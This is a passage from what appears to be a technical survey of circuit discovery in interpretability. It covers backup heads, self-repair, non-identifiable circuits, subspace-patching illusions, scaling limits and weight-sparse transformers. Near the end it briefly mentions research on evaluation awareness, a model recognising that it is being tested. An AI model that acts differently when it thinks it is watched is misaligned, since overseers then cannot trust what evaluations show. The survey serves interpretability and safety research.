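| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for them. But the circuit found on the mixture is faithful to both. A researcher who saw only that circuit and its scores could easily conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks.

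Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both tasks' own circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. Because all three circuits were the same size, the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it was just as faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges must have been unnecessary for that score, which helps explain how the mixed circuit could contain both mechanisms without being larger.

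The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did this, and in 7 pairs neither did. Any shortfall larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, so some failures may have been small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

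Edge overlap was a poor predictor of which circuits would transfer. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Two circuits that share about 70% of their edges may or may not work equally well on each other's prompts.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching. They score every edge on each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and run an ordinary search on each cluster. Scores from different mechanisms are then no longer averaged together.

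In GPT-2 small, this split a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts (continuing a sequence seen earlier in the prompt) into seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits for IOI clusters were close to useless on almost all the sequence prompts, and vice versa. Random groups of prompts gave circuits faithful to both tasks.

Within a single task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits were clearly faithful to different variants in four of those pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. In these tests, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which they knew only because they had written the variants themselves.

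### Several right answers

Suppose the prompts all use the same mechanism, the sample is unlimited and the scores are exact. The search may still have no single answer, a problem known as non-identifiability. A small invented network shows why. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and it has four neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=\max(0,a+b),\quad h_4=\max(0,a+b-1).$$

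The output is $\tfrac12(h_1+h_2)+\tfrac12(h_3-2h_4)$, and the network answers "1" if this is above ¼.

| $a$ | $b$ | Contribution of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Contribution of $h_3$ and $h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still gives the right answer every time if either pair of neurons is removed, so the two pairs are perfect circuits with no neurons in common. They also work differently. One detects when one input is 1 and the other is 0, while the second adds the inputs and cancels the total when both are 1. Testing accuracy on more examples can't decide between them, because the table already contains every possible input. Under a stricter test that required a circuit to reproduce the network's output itself, only the whole network would pass, because each pair supplies only half of that output.

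Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in a trained network. They taught XOR to a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, then tested every possible circuit. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. For each of these, the researchers found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the circuit's activations. In total, the network had more than 45,000 possible explanations.

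More than one explanation remained even when the simplest was preferred. In further tests, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why.

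Chen and colleagues trained edge masks to find an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.04. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit still scored the correct name above the other name in 100% of the test prompts.

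This is good evidence that many subgraphs can do the task, but weaker evidence that the model contains many mechanisms for it. A search that can adjust 32,000 masks can easily fit a choice between two names, and running the same search on a network with scrambled weights would show how much it can achieve by fitting alone. The overlap also depends on what the circuit has to match. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times and required the circuits to match the full model's output distribution, even the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap index of 0.34. The minimum was 0.06 when the circuits only had to give the right answer. The XOR network also had fewer solutions under a stricter test.

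Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backup heads, arguing that the circuits are all active during normal use, but their own ablation complicates this. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. Either the few shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is ablated.

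Their smallest circuit, for example, has just three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. On its own, it predicts the right name 86.7% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it probably attends to every token equally. It would then lower the score of the repeated name twice and the other name once, which leaves the right name with the higher score. This solves the task, but the head behaves differently in the full model.

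### Are different circuits still useful?

Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits meaningful and causally relevant, but regard each as one of many ways to perform the task instead of *the* mechanism behind it. Méloux and colleagues similarly describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help someone control it. They also point out that scientists sometimes accept rival descriptions. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe the same motion in different terms and make identical predictions.

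The comparison with physics is too favorable to circuits, because two circuits that agree on a set of test prompts can disagree when the wording changes. Still, a circuit doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Researchers used the hand-made IOI circuit to predict correctly that repeating the right name would lead GPT-2 to make mistakes, and that result holds whatever other circuits the model contains. Relying on a single circuit is riskier when the goal is to remove an ability, because the model may have another way to do the same thing.

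## What do interventions miss or distort?

Changing one component at a time can miss a component that has a backup, and can make the backup look more important than the component it replaces. The measured effect also depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so one attention head in GPT-2 small ranks first or twelfth depending on the direction of the patch. A patch can also put the network into a state that no input would produce, and the patch may then succeed through a path the model doesn't normally use. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

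### Either one, or both

The OR gates (either component is enough) and AND gates (both are needed) described earlier show why the direction of a patch matters. The table gives the results for a model with a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, where two components, A and B, carry the whole difference:

| Intervention | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
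| Corrupt A in the clean run | 4 → 4, effect 0 | 4 → 0, effect 4 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 → 4, effect 4 | 0 → 0, effect 0 |
| Corrupt both in the clean run | 4 → 0, effect 4 | 4 → 0, effect 4 |

Corrupting components one at a time would miss both parts of an OR gate, and restoring them one at a time would miss both parts of an AND gate.

A dormant backup is even harder to find. Suppose B is inactive in both runs and takes over only when A's output disappears from the clean run. Corrupting A then has no effect because B takes over, and neither does corrupting or restoring B, because its output is the same in both runs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those quantities can tell them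 apart.

### How much do real models repair?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

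Two downstream changes accounted for this self-repair. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 developed its backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

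Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

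Removing a head can lower the correct token's logit by less than the head contributed, partly because of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

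Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that the figure is rough. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. They tested one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and every time when they replaced it with zeros.

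Self-repair probably doesn't ruin circuit discovery. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides them. Partial repair can still change how borderline components are classified, and complete repair can hide even the most important component.

### Backup or counterweight?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" can appear after an ablation even if no component switches on to compensate for the damage. Suppose one neuron raises the answer's logit by 3, and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 1. Removing the first neuron takes away the 3 but also stops the later neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 2. The later neuron looks like a backup because it stops lowering the logit once the first neuron is gone.

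To test whether a component switches on or acts as a counterweight, researchers changed its signal gradually instead of deleting it. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found the one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of its verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on the other. If a component switches on, the response should stay flat and then jump. If it is a counterweight, the response should change in proportion, along a straight, downward-sloping line.

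Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a reliable slope; 52 of these opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others reasonably well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of GPT-2 small, the responses of seven of the ten testable heads fit a line, and all seven heads opposed the signal.

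This is good evidence that much apparent repair is present before any ablation, but weaker evidence that a single explanation covers all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they concede that another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line.

The IOI backups don't all behave alike either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effect of corrupting each one before and after ablating the name movers. Three of the eight had nearly the same effect both times, so they were ordinary contributors. The effect of a fourth grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as a backup's should. The effect of a fifth changed from −0.36 to 0.24, so it hurt the answer in the intact model and helped once the name movers were ablated.

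### The part of a score that belongs to other components

The difference between the corrupting and restoring effects is called the interaction effect. With $Y(x, c(x'))$ again standing for the logit difference on prompt $x$ when component $c$ takes its value from prompt $x'$, it is

$$\text{INT} = Y(x_{\text{cl}}) - Y(x_{\text{cor}}, c(x_{\text{cl}})) - Y(x_{\text{cl}}, c(x_{\text{cor}})) + Y(x_{\text{cor}}).$$

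In the two-component example, INT is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 when either component alone is enough, and 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 when the model needs both. INT is negative when the rest of the model makes the component matter less and positive when it makes the component matter more.

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover, has the largest restoring effect of any head, at 2.575. Adding its interaction effect of −2.281 leaves a corrupting effect of only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers also fall, from between 4th and 12th by restoring effect to between 15th and 128th by corrupting effect. The nine heads that detect the repeated name rank higher by corrupting effect (2nd to 26th) than by restoring effect (19th to 139th), because their output is useful only when other heads are processing the same repetition.

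*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also gives a formula for the size of the effect:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_c^\top \bar H\, \delta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\delta_c$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is how far it moves everything that reaches the later layers by other routes, and $\bar H$ measures how curved the later computation is. If the two prompts are nearly identical, both changes are small and their product is smaller still.

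Heads can be ranked by the effect of corrupting each one or by the effect of restoring it. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For indirect object identification (IOI), the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

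Choosing very similar prompts hides some of the heads involved. When the names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, and ranking heads by the effect of corrupting them leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of those heads ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three different names, so that none repeats.

Groups of components also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. This is a problem for faithfulness scores, which measure a circuit by ablating exactly those 118 heads.

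Compiled Tracr networks are a common test for discovery methods, but in 99 of 129 programs the interaction effect was zero everywhere. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these networks and still fail on a trained model.

### Holding the backups still

One way to find backups is to remove the main components first. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. Removing the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to about 40%.

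The test favours this approach, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing what changed. A researcher also has to know the main components in advance, which is difficult when the circuit is new.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead stop the backups from responding. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

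In a network, the facts held fixed are the values of downstream components, called witnesses. For a set of components $M$ and witnesses $W$, the corrected effect is

$$Y(x_{\text{cl}}, M(x_{\text{cl}}), W(x_{\text{cl}})) - Y(x_{\text{cl}}, M(x_{\text{cor}}), W(x_{\text{cl}})).$$

The method holds some components, the witnesses, at their clean values in both terms, so a dormant backup stays inactive when the researcher corrupts the main component. Researchers don't know in advance which witnesses to hold, so the method averages over random choices. On IOI, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74 without witnesses. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which is the order their usual roles would suggest.

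### Searching over sets

Testing every set of heads is impossible, so *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every attention head the same starting weight.
2. Add random noise to the weights and take the $k$ highest heads as a set. Draw several sets this way.
3. Corrupt each set as a group and measure how far the logit difference falls, with or without witnesses.
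4. Use gradients to raise the weights of heads whose inclusion increases the damage.
5. Repeat, reducing $k$ in stages.

On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the set size $k$ goes from 142 to 7. Large sets can include both a component and its backup, while smaller sets help show which members matter. The final ranking sums each head's gradients over the whole search, with limits so that one lucky draw can't determine its rank.

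Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do alone, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures of what happens without it. The first, called kill, measures necessity. If $Y_C$ is the average logit difference with the circuit's heads corrupted, $Y_{\text{all}}$ the average with every head corrupted, and $Y_{\varnothing}$ the average with none corrupted, then

$$\text{Kill} = \frac{Y_\varnothing - Y_C}{Y_\varnothing - Y_{\text{all}}}.$$

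The second, called net, measures specificity. It is the kill score on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks, with any improvement counted as zero. If corrupting a circuit removes 80% of IOI performance and 10%, 30%, 0% and 20% of performance on four other tasks, its net score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

They average each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight than the benchmark scores described earlier do. The table shows means over five tasks on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Matryoshka Attribution is a recent method trained to keep a circuit and corrupt everything else.

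| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The tuned row is optimistic because its configurations were chosen from 24 to 76 options using the same score it reports. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats exact patching of single heads, the approach that interactions are supposed to undermine. With these settings, it has a clearer advantage in speed, but only on the largest model, Llama, where the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. It was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

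One problem is visible in the net scores but not in kill alone. On four of the five tasks, removing EAP-IG's top heads from Qwen3 damaged the target task as much as removing the strongest methods' top heads did. But on three tasks, it damaged the other tasks even more than the target, because many of the same heads appeared in every circuit.

The witnesses contributed less than the IOI example suggests. None of the three default settings uses them, and holding all eligible witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised net but lowered the other two. The kill test may explain part of this, because it lets every head outside the circuit respond freely. A good score requires removing the backups as well, but witnesses push the search towards the main components. The heads that best explain normal behaviour may therefore be a poor choice for disabling it.

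### States that no input produces

Each intervention so far leaves the network with some activations from one source and the rest from another. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, (1, 1) on clean prompts and (0, 0) on corrupted ones. Patching only the first entry into a corrupted run gives (1, 0). A later neuron that computes max(0, first − second) outputs 0 on every unpatched prompt, but now it outputs 1. Averaging can also produce values that never normally occur. If a component always outputs either 1 or −1, its mean may be 0.

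*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with activations altered by three common methods: patching along the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. With all three methods, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural samples differed from each other, even though the interventions often produced the expected behaviour.

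Unnatural activations aren't always harmful. If nothing later in the network reads the changed entry, its value doesn't affect the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that an earlier remedy, a training penalty for unnatural activations, shrinks their overall difference from natural ones without targeting the harmful part. The paper instead sets up cases where the harmful interventions are known and scores detectors on whether they find them.

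### Waking a dormant path

The most disputed case is subspace patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation only along chosen directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) argues that such a patch can change the output as predicted without intervening on the mechanism the model uses.

A hypothetical activation $(p, q)$ illustrates the geometry. The first entry, $p$, is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later component uses it. Later components use $q$, but it is 0 on both prompts. The activation is therefore $a = (1, 0)$ on A and $b = (-1, 0)$ on B, and it plays no part in making the answers differ.

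Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The patch changes only the part of $b$ that lies along $v$:

$$b + \big(v\cdot a - v\cdot b\big)\,v = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1) = (0,1).$$

The patch sets the second entry to 1, a value it takes on neither prompt, and later components respond. The diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the prompts but has no effect with one that has an effect but is normally dormant. Patching either entry alone, or the whole activation, would do nothing. A subspace patch that works better than replacing the entire activation is therefore a warning sign.

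A method such as distributed alignment search is vulnerable to this problem because it searches for directions whose replacement gives the expected answer, and the diagonal is one of them. Makelov and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on IOI with subspaces of more than one dimension.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Neither objection changes the geometric result that a successful subspace patch can't establish by itself that the model normally uses that subspace. The objections do weaken the case for treating such illusions as common, and for using the definition to rule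 out explanations.

### Which problems have researchers tested in diffusion models?

Of the things interventions can miss, interactions between components have the most direct evidence. In FLUX, for example, turning a dog into a cat took two interventions that rarely or never worked alone. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) scaled down the attention scores of one, two or three heads at a time in a U-Net throughout denoising. This could often stop the model from reproducing a memorised image, but was less effective at stopping one concept in a caption from crowding out another. Crowding out therefore seems to depend on more heads, although an unchanged image doesn't show whether another head took over.

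To measure self-repair directly, researchers would need to record how later components respond to an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did in Chinchilla. Most tracing studies of diffusion models compare finished images, which can't distinguish a component that does nothing from one whose role another component took over after the ablation. That compensation might also happen at a later denoising step. Masked diffusion language models would be easier to test because their output is still a set of token scores.

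The closest comparable test is on a non-diffusion vision model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) ablated blocks individually and together, and compared the results with random changes of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not just on the size of the change. The same control would help in diffusion models, where almost any disturbance changes the image.

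Some interventions on diffusion models visibly destroy the object they were meant to recolour, a sign that the activations may be unnatural. A good-looking picture doesn't rule out unnatural activations, though. In the two-shape models with T5, tripling the "lower right" part of a word's vector moved the shapes as intended, but it could easily have produced a vector that no caption gives. It would be useful to compare this with swapping in the whole vector from a caption that says "lower right". If the swap moved the shapes less, tripling might affect the image through a path that real captions don't use.

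## How well do the methods work on the largest models?

Researchers have found important components in a language model with 70 billion parameters, but explaining what those components do has been harder. At that size, testing every edge exactly is impractical, and in the worst case no fast algorithm can find the smallest circuit even in a simple network. Researchers can instead train models to have small circuits, but these models are small and very inefficient. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will fully explain a large model.

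### From 32,000 edges to 40 million

With edges counted as in ACDC, where each head has separate query, key and value inputs, a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has

$$E = \underbrace{3H\Big[L+(H+1)\tfrac{L(L-1)}{2}\Big]}_{\text{into heads}} + \underbrace{(H+1)\tfrac{L(L+1)}{2}}_{\text{into MLP blocks}} + \underbrace{1+L(H+1)}_{\text{into the output}}$$

edges. For GPT-2 small, this is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491. In large models the total is close to $\tfrac32(LH)^2$, so doubling both the layers and the heads per layer gives about 16 times as many edges.

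| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 80 | 7-fold |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 64 | 5-fold |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 5,200 | 33-fold |
| Edges | 32,491 | 39.7 million | 1,221-fold |
| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion | 598-fold |

Exact patching needs one run per edge, and the computation per run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Chinchilla has about 1,221 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and 598 times as many parameters, so testing every edge takes about 730,000 times as much computation. At ten runs per second, it would take 46 days for a single pair of prompts. More hardware would help less with ACDC than with independent patches, because whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

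Patching whole heads and MLP blocks takes much less compute. At the same speed, 5,200 runs take under nine minutes. Edge attribution patching also avoids the problem.

Methods that use learned features need much of their computing resources to train the transcoders. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Compression reduced the training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to its own layer and every later one, so a 16-layer model needs 136 sets of output weights and an 80-layer model would need 3,240.

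### What no fast search can guarantee

Even if each test took little compute, there would be too many possible circuits to test them all. A network of 50 neurons has about a quadrillion subsets of neurons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether an algorithm could avoid such a search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component.

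One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input. They proved that this is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit can mean considering an enormous number of inputs.

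Finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch is also intractable in the worst case, even in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

Some less ambitious problems are tractable, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and identifying at least one neuron it needs. Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit. In a model with 1,000 neurons, you can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The remaining circuit reproduces the output, but fails without that neuron. This takes at most 1,000 runs, but the circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing.

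Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. This would help explain why ACDC's circuits can contain unnecessary parts, change with the settings and fail on inputs outside the test set.

Testing a short list of suspected backups is also feasible. The IOI circuit has three name movers and eight backups, so there are 2,048 possible subsets to ablate. The compute required depends mainly on the length of the list, so the same check could work in a much larger model if researchers already had such a list.

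These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also leave open how much it would help to accept a circuit whose output is only close to the model's, as researchers normally do. For problems that involve only known inputs, researchers could also translate the search into satisfiability, a logic problem that has good practical solvers.

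### Choosing A, B, C or D

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested existing methods on Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They chose a behaviour that appears only in the largest model of the family. When the models had to answer with a letter, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model scored 32% when graded on the text of the answers instead, so part of its difficulty was matching an answer to its letter.

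The researchers first measured how much each component's own output added to the logit of the correct letter, compared with the average for all four letters, which doesn't require a separate run for each component. Of the 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 from one question into a run on another, they recovered most of the model's accuracy in giving the first question's answer.

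These 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Earlier heads seem to determine which letter these heads copy by moving information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, but the evidence for this earlier part of the circuit is preliminary. Lieberum and colleagues also note that restoring patches find only a cross-section of a circuit, and that they chose to start at the output end.

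The explanation started to fail when the researchers examined which features the "correct letter" heads respond to. On ordinary questions, they could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without harming its performance. They guessed that these dimensions represented an item's position in a list, such as "third option". If so, the compressed heads should still work when the options have different labels.

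Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads barely attended to the labels. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the particular letters A to D.

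Other results were also hard to explain. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, possibly because later components compensated. Lieberum and colleagues call their findings "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". The standard methods ran on the model and found important heads, but the researchers couldn't turn these findings into a description that held up when the labels changed, so computing power wasn't the main obstacle. Researchers also had trouble when they later used attribution graphs to study multiple-choice questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

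### Larger models since Chinchilla

Automated edge searches have often used much smaller models. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning on one of the largest, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, and the largest model in the main benchmark for discovery methods has 8 billion parameters. Many methods have had little testing even at that size. In the toolkit that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, six of the 13 discovery algorithms had passed tests on four families of models, while the other seven had been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

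Researchers have applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose parameter count Anthropic hasn't published. But simpler interventions may be more useful when a developer examines a model for a particular problem. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, which is the model's recognition that it is being tested. In that work, steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. The researchers were changing a behaviour they had already identified, so the result doesn't show whether a circuit could reveal an unknown one.

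### Training models with small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) try to make models easier to understand by changing how they are trained. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

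The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside it was replaced with average activations. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuits severely impaired performance.

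The quotation-mark circuit has nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

A circuit for closing lists provides a stronger test. When one list is inside another, the model has to close two brackets instead of one. One head measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second checks whether the average is high enough. The average falls as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, which were not among the prompts used to find the circuit. The full network did fail on them, and dense models of similar ability made the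 same mistake.

Not every circuit was this clear, and some components in the more complex ones still had several unrelated functions. Even for the three tasks chosen because their circuits looked simple, a person spent about a day interpreting each circuit. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing components with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence in the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

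*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

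They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside learned maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to a four-layer dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. Bridges are evidently a way to find useful changes to the dense model, but this doesn't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit.

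### Is a full explanation still a realistic aim?

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for those problems. It recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only when these fail.

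Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has given a more general reason. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't expect researchers to understand enough of the details to give robust guarantees about a model's behaviour, but he thinks partial understanding has already been useful for safety.

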